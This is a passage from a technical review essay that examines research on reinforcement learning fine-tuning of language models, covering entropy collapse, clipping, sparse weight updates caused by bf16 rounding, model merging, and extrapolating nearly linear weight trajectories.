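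Those experiments trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on general instructions, with a reward model scoring the answers. The entropy of the answer's first token fell with each pass over the data. In a separate comparison, Tomihari split the training data by reward and trained for one pass on each part. First-token entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward part and 2.44 for the low-reward one. This fits the idea that rewarded answers drive the fall, but the evidence is weak because the two parts also contain different prompts.

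If the representation part can't distinguish between contexts, useful learning has to come from the gradient part, which contains $W$. Tomihari noticed that during ordinary training, the output layer reached its final amount of change sooner than any other group of weights. That suggested classifier-first reinforcement learning, which updates only the output layer for one pass over the data and then updates all the weights as usual.

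The output-only pass barely raised the reward, but in the first full pass that followed, reward rose more than in standard GRPO, on average over three runs. The result also held with REINFORCE leave-one-out. The experiment was small, using one model of 2.8 billion weights and a fifth of one dataset, and the new method got an extra pass of training. The output layer changed most for tokens that mark document structure, such as the end-of-text marker and the word "Appendix". The experiment suggests that the output layer's starting point affects how fast training goes. It doesn't test the explanation of falling entropy, which concerns the other part of the kernel.

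### Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones

It is also possible to train with only half of the policy gradient, either the updates that reward good answers or those that penalise bad ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu et al., 2025) argues for penalties. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each half separately, with four updates per batch.

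| Training | Entropy at the end | Maths, one try | Maths, pass@64 | Code and instructions, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| Rewards and penalties | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Rewards only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| Penalties only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

*Average scores in percent, over five maths benchmarks and over one benchmark each for programming and instruction following.*

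Rewards alone and penalties alone each produced about nine tenths of the gain in single-try accuracy, but their effects on variety differed much more. Rewards alone reduced entropy almost to zero and left maths pass@64 slightly below the untrained model's. Penalties alone more than doubled entropy and raised maths pass@64 by five points, but they badly hurt performance outside mathematics, with pass@64 on the instruction-following benchmark falling from 80.5% to 62.1%.

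Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the fall in entropy. They reason that most sampled tokens are already likely, so rewards make likely tokens likelier and penalties make them less likely. The experiment supports the conclusion for this model, but the reasoning is incomplete because of the cancellation that Wang, Xie and colleagues proved. The effect of a penalty depends on which token receives it. In the two-token policy where the likely token is right, penalties on the unlikely token cause four fifths of the first-order fall in entropy, and rewards cause one fifth. The reasoning also doesn't explain why training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on non-positive advantages still raised the average probability of its answers, both right and wrong.

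PPO's clipping could explain part of the difference between the two halves. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping updates with positive advantages lowers entropy and clipping those with negative advantages raises it. When the advantage is positive, clipping puts an upper limit on the probability ratio, which restricts increases for unlikely tokens but not for the most likely ones. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while a token at 0.9 can never reach the limit because that would need a probability of 1.08.

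Rewards-only training is subject only to the clipping that lowers entropy, and penalties-only training only to the clipping that raises it. Running the two halves again without clipping would show how much of the contrast is due to this. (Clipping can even change entropy when the rewards are random.)

### Do entropy controls improve results?

Reinforcement learning traditionally counters falling entropy with a fixed entropy bonus, which Cui and colleagues found hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy rise sharply, and 0.005 kept entropy steady without improving accuracy over the other runs. A KL penalty toward the base model also kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

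They proposed two alternatives that act on very few tokens. Both score each sampled token by multiplying how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the batch average. In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. *Clip-Cov* picks a random 0.02% of the tokens from among those with high scores and removes their gradients. *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty to the highest-scoring tokens to keep their probabilities near what they were when the model sampled them.

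Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both kept entropy much higher than plain GRPO did. With KL-Cov, it was more than ten times higher once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. On seven maths benchmarks, KL-Cov raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Clip-Cov reached 40.4% and 50.3%. The larger model's gain is the best evidence that controlling entropy can improve results. But when Cui and colleagues varied the strength of their methods, they saw no relationship between entropy and performance.

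Jin and colleagues compared more methods, on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had extra pretraining in mathematics.

| Method | Updates per batch | Entropy at the end | Maths, one try | Maths, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 1.28 | 4 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| No clipping | 4 | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
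| Self-adjusting entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 4 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 4 | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 4 | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Random removal of rewarded tokens | 4 | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Less weight on rewarded tokens when entropy is low | 4 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

*Average scores in percent over five maths benchmarks.*

Entropy varies 30-fold in this table, but single-try accuracy varies by only about two points. Two of the five benchmarks have 30 problems each, and one of these was also used to choose which version of each model to test, so differences this small may mean nothing. Clip-Cov matched plain GRPO in single-try accuracy and KL-Cov did slightly worse, so these results don't reproduce the gains Cui and colleagues reported at the same model size. Removing randomly chosen rewarded tokens gave nearly the same single-try accuracy as removing the high-covariance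 ones.

For this model, entropy is more clearly connected with pass@64. Among the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs that Jin and colleagues scored after training on the full dataset, including some that aren't in the table, the four that ended with entropy below 0.02 scored at most 71.3%, while the ten that ended above 0.1 scored at least 72.0%. This makes sense because more varied attempts give the model more chances to find a right answer. But one of those ten runs used ordinary GRPO with one update per batch and no entropy control. Taking fewer steps on each batch raised pass@64 about as much as most of the special methods.

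Entropy also depends on the variety of the training data. With one update per batch, reducing the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616 similar ones lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.024. Single-try accuracy in maths rose by a point, while pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 69.6%. Entropy is therefore a poor way to judge a run's accuracy. Its rank correlation with single-try accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark was 0.63 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

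Longer runs give similar results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion weights and found that those with higher entropy didn't always reach higher final accuracy. GTPO took entropy close to zero early on and still reached 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. By then nearly all its answers were failing, so there was little difference in reward to learn from, and most updates contained no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Clip-Cov doesn't always end this way. *What Broke & Why* describes a Clip-Cov run on a task involving tool use or similar multi-step actions, where entropy fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 and accuracy improved somewhat on the simpler questions.

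## Most stored weights do not change

Policy gradient training can greatly change a model's answers while leaving most of its weights identical, at least in the copy that developers save and release. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, whereas only 6% to 15% were unchanged after SFT.

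The comparison covered ten models and seven algorithms. PPO, GRPO and PRIME train the model on its own newly generated answers. The other four (DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) use existing answers labelled as better or worse, so they aren't policy gradient methods. In the GRPO model from *DeepSeekMath*, 68.5% of the weights were unchanged after training, and in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers, except that the normalisation layers hardly changed.

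Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a PRIME run from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed by the end of the original run. The restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the original. Training the other weights was therefore unnecessary, although it took a complete run to identify them.

They argue that the weights need little adjustment because the training answers are close to what the model already produces. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference to GRPO, which left 69.8% unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The comparison of training data is less controlled than the KL comparison because it mixes base models and training setups.

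### Counting unchanged weights

These percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. In bf16, the gap between neighbouring values is smaller than this tolerance for weights below about 0.002, so a small weight could change and still count as unchanged.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one that is equivalent to checking whether the two stored bf16 values are identical. Across 12 models trained with RLVR, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% across three SFT models. The table shows some of the results.

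| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on maths (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mixed tasks (ProRL) | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on maths and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO on maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on maths | 68.3% |
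| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on maths | 91.7% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models are the fairest comparison, because they share a base model and perform about equally well at maths.

However, SFT doesn't always change more weights than reinforcement learning. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) list an SFT maths model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a policy gradient model with only 46.5%. They use the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 and report 77.4% for DeepScaleR, where Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

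### How rounding hides an update

bf16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.000061 apart. A typical Adam step is about as large as the learning rate, which might be 0.000003.

Suppose a stored weight is 0.0100098, a bf16 value rounded to seven decimal places. One step moves it to 0.0100128, but the nearest bf16 value is still 0.0100098, so the stored weight does not change. If the software keeps only the bf16 copy, even a thousand such steps would leave the weight where it started. The standard setup avoids this by accumulating the steps in a 32-bit master copy and rounding it to bf16 for computation. After 11 steps in the same direction, the master weight passes the midpoint between two bf16 values, and the rounded weight becomes 0.0100708. A weight of 0.0001 would change at the first step, because neighboring bf16 values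 there are only about 0.0000005 apart.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, all trained with GRPO at the same learning rate. About 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step, even though about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, so a lack of gradients cannot explain why most weights did not change. They calculated that 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for one typical step to change their rounded values.

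Rounding also explains why the learning rate and the number format matter. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that storing weights in 32 bits removes most of it without improving task performance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the best learning rate is higher when software adds updates directly to bf16 weights than when it keeps a 32-bit master copy, because larger steps make up for those lost to rounding.

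With a master copy, how many weights are unchanged after a whole run depends on both rounding and whether the steps add up or cancel. One of Zhu and colleagues' setups used 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. If every update pushed a weight in the same direction, it would move by 0.00128, enough to change nearly any weight. If the gradients had random signs, it would typically move by only 0.000036, and about 60% of weights near 0.01 would still round to their original value. The gradients aren't truly random, so this estimate is rough, but it shows that cancelling updates and rounding could together produce about as much sparsity as was observed.

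*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, supports this explanation. The cosine similarity between the current gradient and Adam's running average of earlier gradients was −0.007 in reinforcement learning and 0.997 in SFT. The SFT figure is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches, so the contrast may be overstated. Still, if SFT pushes weights in a more consistent direction, more of them will cross a rounding boundary.

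The same paper shows that sparsity depends heavily on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't rescale gradients, so it makes only small updates to weights with small gradients. On Qwen3-8B, it left 99.99% of weights unchanged, compared with 91.3% for AdamW, a common version of Adam. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was nearly the same, at 55.8% and 55.6%. At least in this run, most of AdamW's changes weren't needed for the gain in accuracy.

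### Singular values and principal directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only makes a deeper pattern visible. In their view, the structure of the pretrained weights steers updates toward particular parts of each weight matrix. They describe that structure using the *singular value decomposition*, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0$$

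The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions of length one, and $u_i$ are the matching output directions. An input along $v_i$ comes out along $u_i$, scaled by the *singular value* $\sigma_i$. If a matrix has singular values 3 and 0.1, it triples inputs along one direction and shrinks inputs along the other to a tenth of their length. The *principal directions* are those with the largest singular values, and they have the most influence on what the matrix does.

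Zhu and colleagues also use *principal weights*, which are individual entries of the matrix. To find them, they add up the pieces with the $k$ largest singular values and select the largest entries of the sum. Measuring curvature directly would take too much computation, so they treat these entries as a stand-in for directions of high curvature, where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the model.

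### The three-gate theory

In the theory, three "gates" act on each update in turn: a limit on how much the policy changes, steering by the pretrained weights, and rounding.

**The KL limit.** Zhu and colleagues model a training step as fitting the policy to a target distribution that gives more weight to high-reward answers. They prove that if the target is close to the current policy, the new policy also stays close to it in KL divergence. If the divergence is at most $K$, and $K$ is small, the change in the weights $\Delta\theta$ satisfies approximately

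$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sensitive the policy is to weight changes in the directions that training uses. The proof assumes that $\mu$ is positive but doesn't estimate it. For $K = 0.001$, the bound is 0.045 if $\mu = 1$ but about 447 if $\mu = 10^{-8}$. Large networks have many weight combinations that barely affect the output, so a very small $\mu$ is plausible.

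The theory also assumes that real training steps behave like the idealised fit. To cover algorithms without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues assume that clipping keeps every probability ratio inside the permitted range, which PPO's clip doesn't guarantee. Any sufficiently small step, including an SFT step, changes the policy only slightly, so this part of the theory doesn't by itself distinguish policy gradient training from SFT. The theory proposes a limit even without a KL penalty, so the finding that the penalty barely affects sparsity doesn't refute it, but switching the penalty off can't test that limit either.

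**Steering by geometry.** The next result uses standard theorems about how matrices respond to small changes. If an update $\Delta W$ has size $\|\Delta W\|_2$ (its largest singular value), no singular value of $W$ can change by more than that. The space spanned by the top $k$ principal directions can rotate by at most an angle $\Theta$ with

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

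If the update has size 0.01 and the gap between the singular values is 0.5, the rotation is at most about 1.1 degrees. If the gap is 0.001, the right side is 10, so the bound gives no information.

These theorems hold for any small update, including a random one. They show that a small update can't greatly disturb well-separated principal directions, but they don't show that training avoids those directions. According to the paper's subtitle, RLVR "provably learns off the principals", but the evidence for this avoidance is experimental.

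**Filtering by precision.** Rounding then hides the smallest updates. This follows from the number format and is the best-supported part of the theory.

### Do updates avoid principal directions?

Zhu and colleagues compared weight matrices before and after training in models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights. RLVR left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. Models trained to use tools or follow human preferences showed the same small changes as those trained with RLVR. However, the measures don't adjust for the size of the update, and a smaller update would usually cause less rotation even if it pointed in a random direction.

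The changed weights coincided with principal weights less often than chance would predict, and with small weights more often. When Zhu and colleagues excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap with principal weights fell further. They interpret this as evidence that training avoids principal weights, but rounding would produce much the same result, because principal weights tend to be large and large weights need larger updates before their stored values change. Comparing the 32-bit updates of principal weights with those of other weights of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations.

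The most direct test of steering used Qwen3-4B-Base. Each attention layer applies a value matrix and then an output matrix. Multiplying both by suitable rotations changes the stored numbers but not the model's outputs, because the rotations cancel. Zhu and colleagues did this in two layers, and in one of them they also shuffled the attention heads (parallel parts of the layer). They then trained the modified model and compared the positions of the weights that training changed with those from an unmodified run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

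They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. The experiment shows that the positions of the changed weights depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, since the architecture and the function computed were the same. But rotating a matrix in this way leaves its singular values unchanged, so the experiment didn't disrupt the part of the geometry that the theorems describe. Rotation leaves a mixture of the old entries in each position, and shuffling the heads moves weights to other positions, so the positions of the updates would fail to match even if training updated the same heads in the same way. For shuffled heads, restoring the original order before the comparison would fix this.

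Zhu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different sets of weights frozen. They used only the pretrained model to choose which weights to freeze.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Accuracy after 320 steps | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
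| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

*Average scores in percent over four maths benchmarks. Shares refer to the linear layers.*

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest accuracy at both points, about 1.5 percentage points below training the other half. This fits the theory, but the differences are small and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Choosing weights by size alone worked about as well as using the singular value decomposition. Rounding could again be responsible, because it hides more of the updates to large weights.

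A LoRA adapter normally starts with no effect on the model. PiSSA, a variant designed for SFT, instead starts the adapter from the weight matrix's top principal directions and freezes the rest of the matrix. If reinforcement learning works best away from those directions, PiSSA shouldn't have an advantage over standard LoRA.

Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA for 200 steps on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using three adapter sizes and three learning rates, and repeated part of the test on Llama-3.2-3B. PiSSA gave no clear improvement, which agrees with their prediction, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier. The collapses are harder to interpret because PiSSA's adapter starts with large values in both of its matrices. The same learning rate can therefore change the full weight matrix more than it does with LoRA, and a fair test would match the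 size of that change between the two methods.

### Different runs change many of the same weights

If the pretrained model determines where updates become visible, separate training runs should change similar sets of weights. Zhu and colleagues tested this on five RLVR models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one. In the query matrix of one middle layer, this overlap averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The other matrices in that layer gave similar results.

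The runs overlap moderately more than chance would predict. A chance overlap of 0.43 corresponds to each run changing about 60% of the weights. At an overlap of 0.58, a weight changed in one run has about a 73% chance of having changed in another, instead of 60%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because two of them are successive versions of ProRL with the same description of their training data.

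Weight size alone could produce this much agreement. Suppose half the weights are small and each has an 88% chance of changing in any run, while the other half are large and each has a 32% chance. Each run would change 60% of the weights, and the expected overlap between independent runs would be about 0.58. Zhu and colleagues use a baseline in which all weights in a matrix are equally likely to change, so it can't rule this out.

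They also found that the changed weights form stripes along rows or columns of the attention matrices, and that the stripes appear early and persist. The stripes suggest more structure than independent rounding would produce, though the sizes of the pretrained weights or their gradients may also be striped. A baseline that kept the distribution of weight sizes in each row and column would be a stronger test.

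Mukherjee and colleagues found similar overlap between DPO runs. Two runs that differed only in random seed each changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other.

### Shared locations and different directions

Wu and colleagues compared the directions of the weight changes in two models trained separately with reinforcement learning from the same base. The cosine similarity between the changes was close to zero in nearly every layer. They conclude that independent runs find different shortcuts.

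This is compatible with the overlap in locations. If one run changes four weights by (1, 1, 0, 0) and another by (1, −1, 0, 0), they change the same two weights, but the cosine similarity is zero. Figures from Wu and colleagues show this pattern in a pair of 7-billion-parameter maths models. The two runs changed 14.3% and 23.3% of the weights, so about 3.3% would have changed in both by chance. In fact, 11.5% did, and almost exactly half of those weights moved in opposite directions in the two runs. The base model may therefore influence which weights change visibly, while the data and random sampling determine which way they move.

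Two runs may also have learned similar things even if the cosine similarity between their updates is near zero, because much of each update may be noise that has little effect on the answers. If the two updates share a useful component one tenth as long as each whole update and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is only 0.01.

Wu and colleagues then tested *model merging*, which combines trained models without further training. The simplest method averages their weights.

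| Models merged | GSM8K, average of the two | GSM8K, merged | MATH, average of the two | MATH, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two RLVR models, 1.5 billion weights | 67.3 | 55.4 | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| Two SFT models, 1.5 billion weights | 68.3 | 70.1 | 49.0 | 45.3 |
| Two RLVR models, 7 billion weights | 89.1 | 82.4 | 76.3 | 63.0 |
| Two SFT models, 7 billion weights | 86.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 71.9 |

*Accuracy in percent. The RLVR rows each show one of three pairs tested.*

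Merging worked badly for the RLVR models at both sizes. At 7 billion weights, the merged model scored below the base model, which reached 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. Merging worked better for the SFT models, although it lowered the smaller pair's accuracy on MATH. The larger pair's gain on MATH overstates the benefit of merging, because one of the two models scored only 45.5% and the merged model beat the other by 0.4 points.

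Wu and colleagues propose a merging method that keeps the update to which its model is more sensitive when two updates conflict. It scored 86.6% and 70.8% on the 7-billion-parameter RLVR pair in the table, much better than simple averaging but below the average score of the two original models.

Whether differing directions cause the poor merges is less clear. Orthogonal updates don't necessarily interfere, and averaging two models also halves the part of each update that the other doesn't share. Wu and colleagues tested another pair of models whose results count against their explanation. DeepScaleR and the programming model DeepCoder both changed 18.5% of the weights, and about nine tenths of those weights moved in the same direction in both models. Yet averaging the two models reduced accuracy on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, to 15.2%, from 32.9% and 36.6% for the originals.

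Some of the scores also look unreliable. DeepCoder reportedly solved 57.3% of MATH but only 4.8% of the much easier GSM8K, which suggests that the scoring program failed to recognise many of its answers. Two different pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models also have identical merged scores on both benchmarks. Merging may therefore damage answer formatting as well as reasoning, and these results can't separate the two effects.

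## Weights move along nearly straight, low-rank paths

Within one training run, most weights change at a roughly constant rate, although separate runs can take a model in unrelated directions. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to fit a straight line to each weight's value over the training steps, and most of the fits were close. If this holds generally, developers could use the first part of a run to predict the later weights and skip some of the training.

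The measure of fit is R-squared, the share of a quantity's variation that the line accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect line and 0 if there is no linear trend. The comparison covered 12 policy gradient runs and one SFT run. The policy gradient runs used seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, three algorithms, and both maths and instruction-following data. In these runs, the median R-squared for weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, and in every run at least 70% of the weights had an R-squared above 0.7.

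| Training | Weights, median R-squared | Weights above 0.7 | Outputs, median R-squared | Outputs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, main run | 0.845 | 79% | 0.831 | 72% |
| GRPO, learning rate ten times higher | 0.835 | 76% | 0.783 | 66% |
| GRPO with plain SGD instead of AdamW | 0.810 | 73% | 0.768 | 63% |
| GRPO on Qwen3-8B, with no SFT first | 0.868 | 82% | 0.829 | 71% |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.732 | 71% | 0.758 | 62% |
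| SFT | 0.426 | 26% | 0.344 | 21% |

For the output columns, the base model wrote 64 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, and each checkpoint assigned a log-probability to every token in those fixed solutions. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely during training, while the probabilities of tokens inside calculations changed little. The log-probabilities that changed most also tended to change most linearly.

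Outputs can curve even when weights move in a straight line, because a transformer multiplies changing weights by changing inputs, which produces a term that grows with the square of training time. Wang and colleagues measured this term in one representative layer and found it very small. This fits with the fact that any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Straight weight paths don't establish the fixed-kernel picture of training, because weights can follow a straight path even if the kernel changes.

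### What could keep the paths straight

The SFT row is not a fair test of whether straight paths are specific to reinforcement learning, because the SFT run used a different model, different data and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times higher than in the main run. Steps that large can make weights overshoot and turn back. SFT on the same model with a small learning rate would be a better comparison.

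Wang and colleagues tested three possible causes of the straight paths. Replacing AdamW with SGD left the paths straight, so Adam's smoothing isn't necessary. Starting from a model without SFT made no difference either. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 42% to 32% but hardly affected R-squared. The last test is the weakest, because a learning rate of 0.00001 is still small.

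They attribute the straight paths to noise. Every token in a right answer gets credit, even the mistakes, so only patterns that recur across many right answers remain after averaging. They also prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, with an error that grows as the weights move from their starting point. The proof assumes *lazy training*, in which the weights move so little that the log-probability gradient of any given answer hardly changes.

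However, the theorem concerns the exact average gradient, so it does not involve noise. The lazy-training assumption would also keep the SFT gradient nearly constant, because that gradient averages the same log-probability gradients over a fixed dataset. The theorem therefore can't explain why reinforcement learning would follow straighter paths than SFT. It essentially attributes the straight paths to the weights moving very little, an explanation the learning-rate test was meant to exclude.

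Wang and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by reversing the training signal for randomly chosen tokens during SFT. The median R-squared rose from 0.426 to 0.582, though it fell again with more noise. But reversing a quarter of the signals also halves the average gradient, which slows learning, and slower learning might straighten the paths by itself.

### What a noisy, steady push would predict

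Suppose each training step moves a weight by a small fixed amount plus independent random noise. If the fixed amount is zero, the weight follows a random walk, but a line fitted to its path still has an average R-squared of about 0.44, because random walks tend to wander away from where they started. The R-squared for SFT is close to this.

A weak fixed push in each step is enough to raise R-squared to the values seen in reinforcement learning. If the noise in each step is 20 times as large as the push, I calculate a median R-squared of about 0.8 after 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues report that individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of the updates, which suggests a push about this strong or somewhat weaker.

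None of their controls rules out this simple model, which applies to both SGD and Adam. Their own explanation is a version of it. The open question is why the average gradient keeps its direction for hundreds of steps while the language model's answers and accuracy change.

Leaving out weights that never changed may also have raised the figures. If the checkpoints were in bf16, rounding would have made weights that wandered back and forth appear unchanged more often than weights that drifted steadily.

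### Extrapolating from two checkpoints

If the paths stay straight, two checkpoints are enough to predict a third:

$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0})$$

$W_{t_0}$ and $W_{t_1}$ are the weights at two observed steps, and $t'$ is a later step. Wang and colleagues extrapolated from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, and found that AIME 2024 accuracy improved up to a predicted step of about 900 and then fell. Any error in the estimated direction causes an error in the predicted weights that grows in proportion to the distance extrapolated, and this eventually outweighs the benefit of extrapolating.

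Alternating between real training and extrapolation limits these errors. A model trained by alternating 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training, which the paper reports as a 6.1-fold speedup. For a target of 40%, the reported speedup was only 1.6-fold, with 900 real steps needed when alternating 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones.

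The formula can also extrapolate the logits, which requires running both checkpoints for every token. This raised the average score on four benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.7%. On the programming benchmark, the ordinary model in this comparison scored 17.9%, but elsewhere in the paper ordinary training scored 28.6% after 1,200 steps. Part of the improvement may therefore come from comparing with a checkpoint that had already deteriorated.

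### Finding the main direction of a trajectory

Two checkpoints contain a lot of noise, so using the whole observed part of the run should help. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. Their method, RELEX, applies singular value decomposition to the path of each weight matrix, stored as a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per weight. Each entry is that weight's change since the start of the run.

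For example, take two weights and three checkpoints:

| Step | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Amount along (0.8, 0.6) | Amount along (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 300 | 2.28 | 1.96 | 3 | 0.2 |

The decomposition finds the two perpendicular directions in the last two columns. The first accounts for 98% of the squared movement, and movement along it grows by 1 every hundred steps. The second looks like noise. A *rank-1* approximation keeps only the first direction. Extending this trend to step 500 gives 5, so the predicted changes are 5 × 0.8 = 4 and 5 × 0.6 = 3.

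Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO on MATH for 500 steps and saved every checkpoint. RELEX predicted each model at step 500 from the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest.

| Model | Before training | Full training | RELEX | Line through two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
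| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |

*Accuracy on MATH, in percent.*

RELEX nearly matched full training, but most of the gain came early. For the smallest model, RELEX's prediction for step 100, 25 steps past the last observed step, scored 67.8%. Extrapolating the remaining 400 steps added less than four points.

Predictions further ahead were much less reliable, as the next table shows for different numbers of observed steps.

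| Model | Predicted step | 50 observed | 75 observed | 100 observed | 125 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 500 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| | 1,000 | 66.3 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| | 1,000 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 61.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 500 | 84.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| | 1,000 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 82.4 | 85.6 |

According to the abstract, RELEX can observe 50 steps and extrapolate to 1,000 with continued improvement. In these results, the model predicted for step 1,000 from 50 observed steps is worse than the one for step 500 in all three cases, and the largest model falls far below its score before training. Observing more steps helps the largest model but hurts the middle one. For each model, the main results also use the number of observed steps that scored highest at step 500, which a developer wouldn't know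 in advance.

### How much a random walk would explain

Wei and colleagues also present the decomposition as evidence that training follows one direction. In a representative weight matrix, the first direction accounted for 81.4% of the variation captured by the top five. Movement along the first direction fitted a straight line with an R-squared above 0.98 in most matrices.

A random walk with no preferred direction would look much the same, because the decomposition picks out the direction of greatest movement and so produces a smooth trend even from noise. For a long walk in very many dimensions, the mathematics of Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk) implies that the first direction accounts for about 84% of what the top five capture, and that position along it fits a straight line over time with an R-squared of about 0.96.

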